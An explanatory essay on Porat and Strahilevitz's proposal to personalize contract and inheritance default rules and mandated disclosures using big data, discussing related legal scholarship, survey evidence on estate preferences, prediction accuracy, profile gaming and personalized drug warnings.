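# Porat and Strahilevitz on personalizing default rules and disclosure with big data

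## What default rules do, and why they might differ between people

Law professors Ariel Porat, of Tel Aviv University, and Lior Jacob Strahilevitz, of the University of Chicago, published *Personalizing Default Rules and Disclosure with Big Data* in the Michigan Law Review in June 2014. They argue that the rules that fill gaps in contracts and wills should differ from person to person, based on predictions from data about what each person would have wanted. They also argue that warnings and other mandatory disclosures should show each person only the information likely to matter to them.

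A default rule is a legal rule that applies unless the people concerned choose something else, whereas a mandatory rule binds them whatever they agree. Contract law needs defaults because no contract covers every event. Craswell (1998) points out in *Contract Law* that even a refusal to enforce incomplete contracts would be a default rule, since it would mean that the parties owe each other nothing.

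The Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in the United States, contains simple examples of default rules. If a buyer and seller never discuss delivery, it takes place at the seller's place of business. If the seller is a merchant in goods of that kind, the contract includes a warranty that the goods are of merchantable quality. Contract law also sets default remedies for breach. A buyer whose seller backs out can normally claim expectation damages, which is enough money to put the buyer in the position that performance would have. The parties may agree on a fixed sum instead, though courts can strike down a sum that amounts to a penalty. Default rules also divide the estate of anyone who dies without a will.

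### Transaction costs and stickiness

The usual economic case for default rules rests on transaction costs, meaning the time, money and effort spent negotiating and writing terms. Porat and Strahilevitz describe several ways a poorly chosen default does harm. Some parties bear these costs to write a different term. Others find the costs too high and accept a rule they would not have chosen. Some deals never happen because the costs of settling the terms exceed the gain from trading.

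Lawyers call a default "sticky" when people rarely change it. In *Impersonal Default Rules vs. Active Choices vs. Personalized Default Rules*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2012) describes a natural experiment in car insurance. New Jersey's default policy was cheaper and did not include a full right to sue, and only about 20% of drivers paid to add that right. Pennsylvania's default policy cost more and included it, and 75% of drivers kept it. Sunstein attributes such results partly to inertia and partly to a belief that whoever set the default was recommending it.

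Sunstein also asked a group of about 75 law students how much of a $120,000 salary they would give up for two extra weeks of vacation. The median answer was $6,000. A second group of about 75 imagined that state law gave them the two weeks unless they waived the right, and their median price for waiving it was $13,000. This is a problem for any theory that lawmakers should copy people's preferences, because those preferences seem to depend in part on the default the lawmakers chose.

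### From types of transaction to individual people

The most influential theory of default rules is the majoritarian one. A majoritarian default is the term that most of the people it covers would have chosen if they had thought about it. The majority then doesn't have to write the term, and only the minority has to opt out. Law-and-economics scholars generally add that contracting parties want to maximize their joint gain, so that the majority's term will also be the efficient one.

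Counting heads can give the wrong answer, however. Schwartz and Scott (2016), in *Default Rule Project*, show this with a simple model of business contracts. Suppose that N pairs of parties face the same gap. A share α of them prefers rule 1 and gains b₁ per pair from it, while the rest prefer rule 2 and gain b₂. Nobody gains anything from the other group's rule, and nobody opts out. Rule 1 is the better default only if

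αN·b₁ > (1 − α)N·b₂, or equivalently b₁/b₂ > (1 − α)/α.

If two-thirds of the pairs prefer rule 1, the right-hand side of the second inequality is one half, so rule 2 is the better default whenever its supporters value it more than twice as much as the majority values rule 1. Schwartz and Scott draw a pessimistic lesson because a drafter would need to know, for every context, the number of contracts, the share of pairs that prefer each rule and the size of both gains.

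In the model, giving each group its own rule recovers the gain that one group loses under a single default. Separate rules are worthwhile if that gain exceeds the cost of telling the groups apart.

Courts and legislatures already tailor defaults to types of transaction. For example, damages are the normal remedy for breach, but when a contract concerns something unique, courts are often willing to order specific performance, which requires the seller to hand over what the contract promised. Porat and Strahilevitz observe that defaults are seldom tailored to the parties' personal characteristics, and they use two invented cases to argue that they should be.

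In the first example, Dan, who uses a wheelchair, buys a large television from an electronics store. Store pickup may be cheaper for most customers, but home delivery would lower the combined costs to Dan and the store. The store can see that he uses a wheelchair and could charge him for delivery. Home delivery would therefore be the better default for him, and either side could still opt out.

In the second, harder case, Steven moves often and feels no attachment to property. Sarah believes that people must keep their promises, rarely moves, and spends months searching for the right place when she does. Each agrees to buy a home from John, who sells homes for a living, and John breaks both contracts. Under current law, Steven and Sarah would typically get the same remedy. Porat and Strahilevitz would award Steven damages and give Sarah the house, and they accept that John might charge her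 more in advance for the heavier obligation.

Their answer assumes that John and the court can verify what kind of buyer each one is. This is a large assumption because, after the breach, Steven also has a reason to present himself as a buyer like Sarah. Even if he would rather have the money, he could use the right to demand the house to negotiate a larger payment from John.

### Defaults that draw out information

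When sellers and courts cannot tell buyers apart, a default that most people dislike may work better than a majoritarian one. The law professors Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner introduced the "penalty default" in 1989. It disadvantages the party who holds private information, so that party has to reveal that information to avoid the default.

Their leading example was *Hadley v. Baxendale*, an 1854 English case. A carrier delivered a mill's broken shaft late, and the court refused to award the mill's owners their lost profits because the carrier could not have foreseen them. Under the rule from that case, the victim of a breach recovers only foreseeable losses. A customer with an unusual amount at stake therefore has a reason to tell the carrier beforehand. The carrier can then charge more, take greater care or turn the job down. Without this limit, the customer could keep quiet and pay the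 ordinary price.

Several scholars have criticized this reasoning. Jason Johnston argued that customers will stay silent anyway, because revealing how much they value the contract invites the other side to raise the price. Adler (1999), in *The Questionable Ascent of Hadley v. Baxendale*, objected that the theory treats the losses from a breach as certain when they are a matter of chance. Eric Posner (2006) made the broadest criticism in *There Are No Penalty Default Rules in Contract Law*, arguing that every default, including a majoritarian one, makes the people who dislike it reveal something when they opt out. He concluded that, since opting out is costly, the law should choose the default that the fewest people will want to leave. Ayres defended penalty defaults against both Posner and the economist Eric Maskin, whose *On the Rationale for Penalty Default Rules* he read as denying that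 they are efficient.

Porat and Strahilevitz take a middle position. They expect penalty defaults to matter less as firms learn more about their customers, but they still see a use for the wider category of minoritarian defaults, which includes rules that most people would not choose but can easily opt out of. Posner thought it unlikely that opting out would burden the minority more in total than the majority, but Porat and Strahilevitz think it could once people have to reveal their personal traits.

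Suppose John cannot tell Steven from Sarah. If damages are the default, Sarah has to reveal her preference or her character to get specific performance. If specific performance is the default, the stronger remedy does Steven no harm, but John can give him a reason to reveal his by offering a lower price to buyers who accept damages. Either default can lead buyers to reveal the information, so the choice between them depends on who can reveal it more easily.

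A default that only a minority of buyers prefers can be better if the majority can reveal their preference at a lower cost. Suppose 60 buyers are like Steven, who prefers damages and can reveal that for $10, and 40 are like Sarah, who prefers specific performance and can reveal that for $50. If damages are the default, the 40 buyers like Sarah must reveal their preference, at a total cost of $2,000. If specific performance is the default, the 60 like Steven must do so, for $600. The costs can differ this much because some buyers would have to disclose an embarrassing trait. Porat and Strahilevitz give the example of a neurotic buyer who would prefer the seller not to know.

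### Earlier proposals and the limit on tailoring

Scholars had discussed tailored defaults before 2014. In *Preliminary Thoughts on Optimal Tailoring of Contractual Rules* (1993), Ayres argued that lawmakers could fit defaults to market conditions or to the attributes of the parties, and should weigh the added precision against the added complexity. In *An Experiment in the Optimal Precision of Contract Default Rules* (2006), Geis modeled that trade-off for the *Hadley* rule, using data from marketing research. Simple defaults often did better than complex ones, although Geis had to assume the values of some variables. In *Deciding by Default* (2013), Sunstein called personalized default rules "the wave of the future" and compared uniform defaults with personalized ones and with "active choosing", which requires people to decide for themselves.

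Porat and Strahilevitz acknowledge all three, but they complain that Ayres and Geis lumped personal traits together with market conditions, and that Sunstein treated personalization briefly without explaining how courts would apply it. They added a general theory, applications ranging from inheritance to labor law, and a method, which is to copy the choices of a well-informed sample of similar people.

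Porat and Strahilevitz also accept Ayres's view that tailoring should stop where more precision costs more than it saves. Craswell lists the costs. Detailed rules take longer to draft, and where lawmakers cannot write a rule for every type of party, they fall back on vague standards, which make litigation more expensive, judicial error more common and results less predictable.

Porat and Strahilevitz reply that data can reduce these costs. Under their preferred scheme, a consumer's terms would be fixed before the sale. The consumer could ask to see them, and a court could later consult them as easily as a written contract. They also suggest that people might find a personalized rule easier to guess than a uniform one, since it would be whatever people like them want. This is less convincing, partly because, as they concede, a sample with time and information may choose differently from an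 ordinary shopper in a hurry. They are skeptical about personalized defaults in one-off contracts between two consumers. They also worry about judges who personalize after a dispute has begun, because any litigant could then escape a precedent by claiming to be a different sort of person from the party in the earlier case.

### A uniform alternative

Five years later, Strahilevitz and Luguri (2019) proposed a default that would be the same for all consumers. *Consumertarian Default Rules* argues that when a consumer contract leaves a point open, courts should supply the term that most consumers expect and ignore what the firm would have wanted. A survey can establish what consumers expect, but a firm's preference is harder to reconstruct because it depends on competition and on how much customers notice, and a firm already in court may have good reason to misstate it. The firm also drafts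 the contract, so it can write a different term if it dislikes the default.

Firms may respond by writing longer contracts. The law professor Lauren Willis found that banks were very good at persuading customers to waive a default protection against overdraft fees. Strahilevitz and Luguri would therefore let lawmakers require separate, conspicuous consent for each departure from what consumers expect.

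The proposal works only if consumers broadly agree with one another. To test whether they do, Strahilevitz and Luguri surveyed 1,955 American adults about privacy at companies such as Google, Facebook and the genetic testing firm 23andMe. The sample closely matched the census on age, gender, race and region. They randomly assigned respondents to describe either what companies may or must do now, or what the rule should be. The table gives some of the answers, either as the share who said yes or as the average on a scale from 1 (complete disagreement) to 7 (complete agreement).

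| Practice | The rule now, according to respondents | What the rule should be |
|---|---|---|
| Companies must encrypt email data | 4.85 | 5.60 |
| 23andMe must encrypt genetic data | 4.97 | 5.75 |
| 23andMe may sell genetic data for drug research | 3.38 | 2.08 |
| 23andMe may store genetic data | 74% | 23% |
| Facebook may store facial data | 67% | 36% |
| Google may collect location while its map app is in use | 5.16 | 4.11 |

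Personalization would add little for encryption, because most respondents both expected and wanted it in every setting the survey covered, although no federal law broadly requires it. Personalization would be more useful for location data. Responses averaged 4.11 on a seven-point scale, with a very wide standard deviation of 2.17, so any single default would go against the wishes of a large group.

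About 38% of those asked about a $150 smart speaker said they would pay extra for one that did not share their data, and the average amounts they named ranged from $58 to $79. By Schwartz and Scott's inequality, the rule this minority prefers would be the better single default if its members valued it more than about 1.6 times as much as the other 62% valued theirs. With groups of this size, a single default for everyone loses a good deal of value whichever group's preference it follows.

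Strahilevitz and Luguri write that customizable contracts bring greater benefits when consumers' views vary more, and that their own approach offers little help when opinion is evenly split. For personalization to be justified, someone must also be able to predict which view a given consumer holds. Strahilevitz and Luguri reported results for the sample as a whole and did not test whether age, personality or past behavior predicted the answers. Whoever sets a personalized default would also still have to choose between consumers' expectations and their preferences. When Strahilevitz and Luguri asked about Verizon's storage of customers' locations, 65% said the company was allowed to do it and 65% said it should not be.

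## How personal data would set a default rule

Porat and Strahilevitz introduce their proposal with inheritance. Most people leave no will, so state law divides their estates. The rules already depend on family structure, such as whether the person had children or living parents, but the division varies by state. Listokin and Morley (2023), in *A Survey of Preferences for Estate Distribution at Death Part 1*, compared the rules for married people whose only children come from that marriage. Counting the District of Columbia as a state, 19 states give the surviving spouse everything. Another 21 split the estate equally between spouse and children, often after giving the spouse a fixed sum, and 11 usually give the spouse less than half.

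Porat and Strahilevitz accept the usual view that default inheritance rules should follow the wishes of the person who died. They argue that the person's own traits and behavior could reveal those wishes more accurately.

### Separate rules for husbands and wives

The simplest version of the proposal is crude personalization, which assigns people a default rule based on one visible trait. Some employers already set workers' default retirement contributions by age. For inheritance, the trait could be sex. Porat and Strahilevitz cite research in which 55% of married fathers left everything to their spouse, compared with 34% of married mothers. On average, husbands left 80% of their estates to their wives, and wives left 40% to their husbands. One explanation is that widowers are more likely than widows to remarry and spend the inheritance on a second family, which gives wives more reason to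 leave property directly to their children.

Even if these figures are right, a rule based on sex would fail to match what many people want. Among 100 married fathers and 100 married mothers who follow the pattern, a single default that gives the spouse everything would suit 89. A single default that gives the spouse some smaller share could suit at most 111. Using the first default for fathers and the second for mothers could suit at most 121. The true number would be lower, because people who want to leave a spouse less than everything disagree about how much to leave.

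The figures are also weak evidence of what American couples want today because they come from such varied records. Porat and Strahilevitz took them from a review by the legal scholar Daphna Hacker and, for the first pair, also from a study of Sacramento estates between 1890 and 1984. Hacker's article, *The Gendered Dimensions of Inheritance* (2010), covers 23 studies from different parts of the world. One was her own study of 743 inheritance files from the Jewish population of central Israel, according to a review of the article in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship.

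### What people without wills want

Porat and Strahilevitz assumed that people without wills want roughly what will-makers of the same sex want. They said researchers should test this assumption, since people who die without wills tend to be younger and poorer. Researchers cannot test it by studying wills, because people without wills leave no record of their wishes.

Listokin and Morley instead had the polling firm YouGov survey 9,000 living American adults, including an extra sample of 500 who lived with an unmarried partner. Respondents described their families and then divided their property, in percentages, as if they were about to die. Married people whose children all came from that marriage gave their spouse an average of 52%. The answers clustered around 0%, 50% and 100%, so the average describes few of them.

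Among married respondents overall, women gave their spouse about 10 percentage points less than men with similar characteristics did, a much smaller gap than the 40 points in the older figures. In families with children only from the marriage, women were more likely than men to leave their spouse nothing or half, and less likely to leave everything. A default that gave widowers 10 points less than widows would therefore match very few people's wishes.

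The assumption about wills also fails, because people without wills in those same families gave their spouses less than will-makers did. But once Listokin and Morley controlled for age, income, education and other characteristics across all married respondents, the difference reversed, and will-makers gave about 4.5 points less. So the original gap seems to reflect who makes wills. A rule that copied will-makers of the same sex would give younger and poorer people the preferences of older and richer ones. Matching people by age and income as well would remove much of this error.

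Taylor Poppe's earlier survey of 1,975 adults, reported in *Choice Building* (2021), found a similar gap before controls. She asked people to divide an estate between a spouse and a parent. Those without wills gave the spouse 67% on average, and those with wills gave 72%. Men's and women's answers did not differ significantly. However, unmarried respondents had to imagine a spouse, and they gave that spouse much less than married respondents did. Listokin and Morley compare this method to predicting a German election by asking Texans how they would vote if they lived in Berlin.

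Both surveys also show how hard it is to predict an individual's wishes. Statisticians often measure a prediction by the share of variation it explains:

R² = 1 − (variance of the prediction errors ÷ variance of the actual answers).

R², the share of variation that a prediction explains, is 0 if the prediction gives everyone the average answer and 1 if it is perfect. The typical error is √(1 − R²) times the error from guessing the average for everyone. For married people, Listokin and Morley's full set of characteristics, including sex, age, race, education, income and whether they had children, explained 12% of the variation in gifts to spouses. Using these characteristics therefore made the typical error only about 6% smaller than guessing the average.

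The characteristics Taylor Poppe studied accounted for about 10% of the variation in her survey, and she concluded that more finely tailored inheritance rules were not yet realistic. Neither survey included purchases or online behavior, so neither shows how predictive richer data would be. Taylor Poppe also pointed out that nobody had collected survey data on the necessary scale and that it was unclear who would.

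### Matching people to a paid sample

Porat and Strahilevitz's main proposal is granular personalization, which sorts people by many traits and past behaviors combined. They suggest, for example, that conservative women might divide their estates differently from liberal women, and that conservative women in cities might differ from those in rural areas.

The scheme begins with one million Americans, whom Porat and Strahilevitz call "guinea pigs". A government agency such as the Census Bureau, or a group of companies, would pay them modestly to study contract terms and choose the ones they want. With plenty of time and good information, they would in effect read the fine print for everyone else. The agency would then look for patterns linking their choices to their personalities, demographic characteristics and observed behavior.

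Next, a clustering method would group similar people and match the other 314 million Americans to the guinea pigs they most resemble. Each person's defaults would be the choices those guinea pigs had made. Porat and Strahilevitz compare this to Netflix, which predicted how much a customer would like a film from the ratings of customers with similar tastes. Netflix needed its customers to rate films, but most people in this scheme would not have to do anything, because their ordinary purchases and online activity would supply the data.

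Finally, the firm would fix the terms before the consumer signs, and the law could require the firm to keep a copy even if the consumer never asked to see them. If the guinea pigs later changed their minds, existing contracts would stay the same.

One million people is a small sample once they are sorted by many characteristics. Twenty yes-or-no facts produce 2²⁰ combinations, or slightly more than a million, which leaves about one guinea pig for each. Larger groups give more reliable answers but ignore more of the differences between people. Even with 100 guinea pigs in a group, a 55 to 45 result in favor of a term has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it doesn't establish what most people of that type want. Porat and Strahilevitz acknowledge that the details of clustering matter a great deal, including what happens to people on the border between two groups.

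Porat and Strahilevitz also offer a more modest alternative, in which an agency would send consumers a questionnaire about their preferences, traits and past behavior and use the answers to set their defaults. Under either version, people could look at their profile and ask for changes.

### Firms, agencies or courts

Porat and Strahilevitz describe three ways to put personalized defaults into practice. Firms could use what they already know about their customers to set terms when they make a contract. A regulator such as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau could decide which terms suit which types of consumer and require firms to offer them. Or courts could fill gaps in the contract after a dispute has begun, relying on expert testimony about what similar people chose.

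An example from housing law shows how the court version would work. A tenant rents a two-bedroom apartment for $600 a month, about half the usual neighborhood rent. Plaster starts falling from the second bedroom's ceiling, and the lease has no term about the apartment's condition. In most American states, leases carry an implied warranty of habitability, so the tenant could leave and stop paying rent if the landlord refused to fix the ceiling. Porat and Strahilevitz would have the court look at the tenant's history. The court would treat the lease as having no warranty if the tenant regularly gave up quality to save money, but would apply the warranty if the tenant usually paid extra for comfort. They present these links between spending and legal preferences as hypotheses for researchers to test.

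Porat and Strahilevitz would rather have firms or regulators than courts set personalized default terms, because judges have no experience with this kind of data analysis. Consumers can also see their terms in advance when a firm or regulator sets them. If a court set the terms, a tenant whose plaster fell would learn them only afterward.

This preference creates a difficulty for Porat and Strahilevitz's leading example. They propose that a court divide an intestate person's estate by analyzing that person's behavior as a consumer and finding guinea pigs who behaved similarly. The analysis would happen after death, when the person can no longer correct it. They also predict that many people could save the cost of a will because the default would come close to their wishes, but a careful person would want to see the default before relying on it. An agency could solve both problems by calculating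 each person's default while they are alive and letting them check it.

### What data could predict in 2014

Porat and Strahilevitz argued that data about behavior are useful largely because they reveal personality. Psychologists often describe personality with the "Big Five" traits: extraversion, neuroticism, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. Porat and Strahilevitz cite a study in which researchers gave personality tests to Swiss smartphone users and tracked their phone use for 17 months. Extraverts received more calls and talked for longer, while conscientious people used email more and YouTube less. In another study they cite, researchers at Microsoft and Cambridge University predicted three of the traits from Facebook activity.

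Organ donation provided a more direct test of whether personality predicts a legal preference. Earlier studies disagreed. A Turkish study built a personality model that explained 19% of the variation in people's intention to become donors, while a larger Dutch study found no link between the Big Five and willingness to donate one's body to science. Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler therefore surveyed about 340 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They found no significant relationship between any Big Five trait and being an organ donor. Political and social attitudes were better predictors. Self-described social conservatives were less likely to be donors, and social conservatism alone explained 9% of the variation in donor status.

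The table's last column converts these figures into the share of people a prediction would place in the correct half of the population, such as the more extraverted half, if predictions and outcomes both follow a bell curve. A coin toss would get 50% right. For organ donation, the calculation treats willingness to donate as a scale.

| Prediction | Variation explained | Reduction in typical error | Placed in the correct half |
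|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion, from Facebook activity | 33% | 18% | 69% |
| Neuroticism, from Facebook activity | 26% | 14% | 67% |
| Conscientiousness, from Facebook activity | 17% | 9% | 64% |
| Organ donation, from social conservatism | 9% | 5% | 60% |

Even the best of these predictions would put about three people in ten in the wrong half. Errors also compound when data predict a trait and the trait then predicts a choice. Suppose online activity explains 17% of the variation in a trait, and the trait explains 19% of the variation in willingness to donate. If the activity has no other connection with donation, it explains only about 3% of the variation in willingness. The guinea-pig scheme can avoid this by linking behavior directly to choices. But without a theory of why two things go together, a correlation is more likely to be a coincidence.

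These results come from the methods of the early 2010s, and newer methods may predict much better. Porat and Strahilevitz thought that 9% was probably too little to justify different organ donation defaults. If later research found stronger links, they suggested presuming consent only for very socially liberal people who also scored low on a scale of traditionalist attitudes, and treating everyone else as a nondonor unless they had said otherwise. This is a sensible way to use a weak predictor, since it changes the default only for people whose preferences can be predicted with the most confidence.

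Porat and Strahilevitz respond to the problem of error by arguing that every default is a statistical guess. A uniform rule also gives many people terms they don't want, so a personalized rule only has to make fewer mistakes. This argument is persuasive when giving someone an unwanted term does about as much harm as withholding a wanted one. But in the falling plaster example, a tenant with an unwanted warranty pays slightly too much rent, while one who wrongly loses the warranty may be stuck with an unsafe room. Porat and Strahilevitz accept that some protections may be important enough to apply to everyone who has not explicitly given them up.

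### Gaming the profile

If behavior determines people's legal terms, some people will change their behavior to get better ones. In the 2000s, a Canadian credit-card company discovered that customers who bought carbon monoxide detectors, or felt pads to protect their floors from furniture, were exceptionally good credit risks. The finding became much less useful once it was public, because anyone planning to apply for a mortgage could buy felt pads first.

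Porat and Strahilevitz think the problem of people faking their profiles to get better default terms is manageable. Companies keep most of their prediction methods secret, and people who work out how to beat them have little reason to tell others. Buying unwanted products or taking up boring hobbies takes money and time, and it is often easier to ask for a different term or pay a higher price. Pretense is also hard to keep up. A hasty shopper who poses as a careful one to get a right to return goods will be found out after several returns. A false profile may also lead to unsuitable terms in other contracts.

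However, the argument from secrecy conflicts with other parts of the proposal. People can check and correct their profiles only if they know what is in them, and the more they know, the easier the profiles are to manipulate. A consumer who can ask for a correction doesn't need to buy felt pads to change the profile. The best protection is probably to charge more for generous terms, so that people gain little by pretending to want them. Crude personalization largely avoids the problem because people cannot easily change their age or sex.

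### Precedent

Porat and Strahilevitz suggest that courts could personalize only when a contract doesn't address an issue, which would make it harder for litigants to escape precedents by pointing to their personal traits. An ambiguous phrase in a contract would usually have the same meaning for everyone. They note that a federal appeals court has allowed identical contract language to mean different things in different contexts, despite complaints that this would unsettle existing contracts. Personalization would also limit class actions, in which one person sues on behalf of many, because that person's claims must be typical of the group's.

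### When people and relationships change

Sunstein objected that the best default for a person could change from year to year, or even hour to hour. Porat and Strahilevitz reply that preferences about defaults depend partly on personality, which is fairly stable in adults. They cite a study that followed people from age 33 to 42, in which the average correlation between earlier and later personality scores was 0.85 for men and 0.78 for women. Over several decades the correlations are much lower, between 0.20 and 0.38 for some traits in some studies.

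People's wishes about inheritance can change even if their personalities don't. In Listokin and Morley's survey, married people with children or grandchildren gave their spouse about 19 points less than similar people without them. Older people gave their spouse more, with a difference of about 27 points between ages 20 and 80, though this may partly reflect differences between generations. A default based on old data could therefore be badly wrong.

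In *Big Data and the Modern Family*, Kreiczer-Levy (2019) objects that bequests depend on relationships, and that excluding someone from an estate by algorithm sends a message. Listokin and Morley's results for unmarried couples support the first point. People gave their partner about 10 points more if they lived together, 8 more if they were engaged and 7 more if they shared a pet. The characteristics, including facts like these, explained 23% of the variation, almost twice as much as for married people. Guinea pigs who resemble the deceased in shopping habits and personality may have had different relationships with their families.

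Porat and Strahilevitz's main safeguard is that anyone can reject personalization. Someone whose life has changed after a divorce or bankruptcy could choose the majoritarian default instead. If the other party agreed, the contract could even use someone else's defaults, such as those of the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. For inheritance, people can opt out by writing a will, but the default governs those who never get around to it.

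Porat and Strahilevitz would also accept the reverse, with everyone keeping today's uniform rules unless they ask for personalized ones. This would protect people from unwanted predictions, but few might sign up. When American law let financial companies share customers' information unless the customers objected, only about one in 200 opted out.

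## Tailoring warnings and other disclosures

People can reject a default rule only if they know about it, and the law usually relies on mandated disclosure to inform them. Lenders must state their interest rates, doctors must describe the risks of treatment, and manufacturers must print warnings on their products. Porat and Strahilevitz would use data to tailor these disclosures too.

### Why disclosures grow

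Porat and Strahilevitz were responding to two law professors, Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, who reviewed studies from many fields in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010) and concluded that disclosure laws rarely help people make better decisions. Ben-Shahar and Schneider found several hundred such laws in California, Michigan and Illinois alone.

Part of their explanation is that disclosure mandates "tend to grow and rarely shrink". New complaints give lawmakers reasons to require more information. Lawmakers consider each disclosure separately, so they seldom ask how many others already take up people's attention. If a mandate is vague, firms that fear penalties disclose everything they can think of. Even short disclosures can be too long. The warnings that American police give suspects about their rights average 96 words, while research that Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite suggests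 people can process fewer than 75.

Summarizing *More Than You Wanted to Know*, his later book with Schneider, Ben-Shahar (2014) wrote that disclosure "cannot be fixed". They added in *Response to Disclosurites*, an essay for The Regulatory Review, that decades of attempts to simplify disclosures had made almost no difference.

Porat and Strahilevitz reply that the strongest criticisms apply only to impersonal disclosure. Online shops warn single men who live alone about a medicine's effects in pregnancy, and warn childless people in retirement communities about parts that a toddler could swallow. Removing irrelevant warnings would make the remaining ones easier to notice. Ben-Shahar seems to have come to see some promise in this idea, because his 2021 book with Porat, *Personalized Law*, includes mandated disclosures among the rules that lawmakers could personalize.

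Personalization would make warnings shorter and more relevant, but people can still misunderstand them. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite research on European Union guidelines that define a "common" side effect as one that affects 1 to 10% of users. Patients thought the word meant about 45%.

The claim that people ignore disclosures is also too strong for some products. *Transitioning to quick response codes for patient information leaflet delivery* (2025) surveyed 330 patients about the leaflets that come with medicines. Only 19% read the whole leaflet, but 68% read the section on side effects, which means many patients do some of the filtering themselves.

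Disclosure can also work when consumers don't respond to it. Another essay in The Regulatory Review reports that large American water utilities cut their violations by 30 to 44% after they had to disclose contaminant levels, even though customers had little ability to switch suppliers. Personalization might weaken this pressure unless the full disclosure stayed public.

### From wording to content

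Porat and Strahilevitz first consider changing how a message is worded. A government that wants people to flee a hurricane, or parents to put babies to sleep on their backs, could phrase its advice differently for different personalities. Governments already translate warnings and design anti-smoking advertisements for teenagers. Personalized nudges use psychology to steer people while leaving their options open. Tor (2024), in *Personalized Behavioral Regulation Is Here*, describes them as the most developed form of personalized law.

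Porat and Strahilevitz argue that if tailoring the wording is acceptable, tailoring the content should be too, provided that everything people see is true. This doesn't follow so easily, because when only the wording varies, everyone in the hurricane's path still learns that they should leave. When the content varies, a person who never sees a warning may not learn of the danger at all.

To decide which warnings to show, Porat and Strahilevitz would again use guinea pigs, the paid sample whose choices set other people's defaults. The guinea pigs would read various disclosures and rate how useful each one was, immediately and again several weeks after the treatment or purchase. Other people would see the warnings that guinea pigs like them had found useful, and could ask for the full list.

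For example, parents of a child with a peanut allergy would see peanut warnings constantly, perhaps including an "Are you sure?" message in the checkout line. Other parents wouldn't see them. A parent with no allergies at home who was buying snacks for a kindergarten class would have to ask for allergy information.

That last case exposes a weakness in the scheme, because the profile describes the buyer's household but the danger is to someone else's child. The parents who need the warning are those who forget to ask about allergies. A shop could reduce the problem by asking whether the food is for a group, or by showing serious allergy warnings to everyone.

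Ratings would also be a poor guide to rare dangers. If all one million guinea pigs took a drug that harmed 1 user in 500,000, only about two would be harmed. The others could say whether the warning interested or worried them, but not whether it had protected them. Ratings given after several weeks would also miss side effects that take months to develop.

### A drug with a rare side effect

Porat and Strahilevitz's most detailed example comes from medicine. A drug causes a serious side effect in 1 of every 500,000 people who take it for a long time. It works best when taken for a long time, but even a week or two helps somewhat. A doctor prescribes the drug without mentioning the side effect, and the patient suffers it and sues.

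American courts commonly judge such cases by what a reasonable patient would want to know. *Reimagining Informed Consent* (Koch 2024) traces this standard to two court decisions from about half a century ago. Courts also ask whether a reasonably prudent patient would have agreed to the treatment after hearing about the risk. Ben-Shahar and Schneider complain that the standard gives doctors little guidance. Aspirin has more than 20 listed side effects, from heartburn to life-threatening allergic reactions, and it is unclear which a doctor should mention.

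Porat and Strahilevitz would instead ask whether the disclosure suited a patient of that type. In their example, the doctor consults a FICO Adherence Score, which the credit-scoring company FICO calculates from a patient's credit report to predict whether the patient will take medicine as prescribed. The doctor then calculates:

risk to this patient = predicted chance of long-term use × 1/500,000.

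The table shows the results for two patients and what would happen to 10 million patients with each score if the predictions were accurate on average.

| Predicted chance of long-term use | Risk the doctor calculates | Long-term users among 10 million patients | Expected cases of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 10 million | 500,000 | 1 |
| 95% | About 1 in 526,000 | 9.5 million | 19 |

Porat and Strahilevitz would let the doctor leave out the warning for the first patient, since a warning can itself cause symptoms or lead to poor decisions. The second patient's risk might be high enough to require a warning.

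However, neither calculated risk matches the risk a patient will actually face. Patients who stop early run no risk of this side effect, and those who continue run a risk of 1 in 500,000 whatever their score. A patient who was expected to stop but keeps taking the drug therefore faces 20 times the risk the doctor calculated. She also loses the chance to decide whether the extra benefit of long-term treatment is worth the risk.

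For a side effect this rare, the expected loss is tiny. It would be much larger if the side effect affected 1 in 500 long-term users. The calculated risk for a low-scoring patient would still be only 1 in 10,000, but about 1,000 of every 10 million such patients would be harmed. It would be better to give the warning when a patient renews the prescription, because the doctor would then know who had continued taking the drug and would not need a credit report to predict it.

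Porat and Strahilevitz would also let doctors consider patients' attitudes. A doctor might tell a cautious patient more and a risk-taker less, and might describe an unlikely side effect to a highly neurotic patient only if the patient asks. As a safeguard, the doctor could tell patients how their profile describes them and invite corrections. This would catch some errors, but a patient told that she seems relaxed about risk still wouldn't know which warnings the doctor will omit.

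Their vaccination example is harder to defend. When most children are already vaccinated, a parent who hears about side effects may decide to rely on everyone else's immunity. Porat and Strahilevitz suggest that doctors could stay silent about side effects unless they are asked or the patient resembles those who suffered them in trials. This would protect public health by withholding information that many parents might want. The main justification for personalized disclosure is that people see what they would find useful, and it would not apply here.

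### Who bears the loss

Some people will suffer a harm they weren't warned about because their profile made it seem too unlikely. Porat and Strahilevitz say that courts should not award these people compensation and that social insurance should support them instead. Doctors and firms do not receive all the benefits of shorter disclosures, so if they had to pay for every harm they failed to mention, they would have reason to warn everyone about everything again. Porat and Strahilevitz do support liability when negligent or reckless profiling puts someone in the wrong category and harm results.

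A court would have difficulty telling these situations apart. If a score gives a patient a 5% chance of continuing with a drug, about one in 20 such patients should continue, so her doing so doesn't show that the score was wrong. To show that, she would need records for many patients with the same score. If 20% of them had continued, the score was inaccurate, but she would still have to prove that someone had been careless. If she could not, and no social insurance covered the injury, she would bear the loss herself.

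Appelbaum, Bonnie and Siegal (2012), in *Personalized Disclosure by Information on Demand*, offer an alternative that lets patients decide how much to hear. Porat and Strahilevitz describe two versions. In the first, patients choose at the start between very detailed, moderately detailed and basic information, and cannot later sue for not having been told more. In the second, patients use software that links to more detail about each risk. The software records what they chose to read, and either side can use the record in court.

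Porat and Strahilevitz object that so many choices could be stressful, especially for patients who know they may lose a legal right by skipping a link. But under their own scheme a patient can lose much the same right without making any choice. Appelbaum and colleagues' approach also produces clearer evidence, since a court can see what the patient asked for instead of having to assess a statistical profile. Its weakness is that patients must decide how much they want to know before they know what there is to learn. Guinea pigs' ratings could help by determining which risks appear first, while the patient decides how far to read.

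### Does disclosure avoid the objections to personalized defaults?

Porat and Strahilevitz think personalized disclosure faces fewer and weaker objections than personalized defaults. People have little reason to fake a profile when they can ask for more information, and the system can adjust as they change. Porat and Strahilevitz also expect no cross-subsidies, in which one group of buyers pays through a shared price for a right that another group uses more, and no serious problem of legal uncertainty. The main remaining objections concern privacy and stereotyping.

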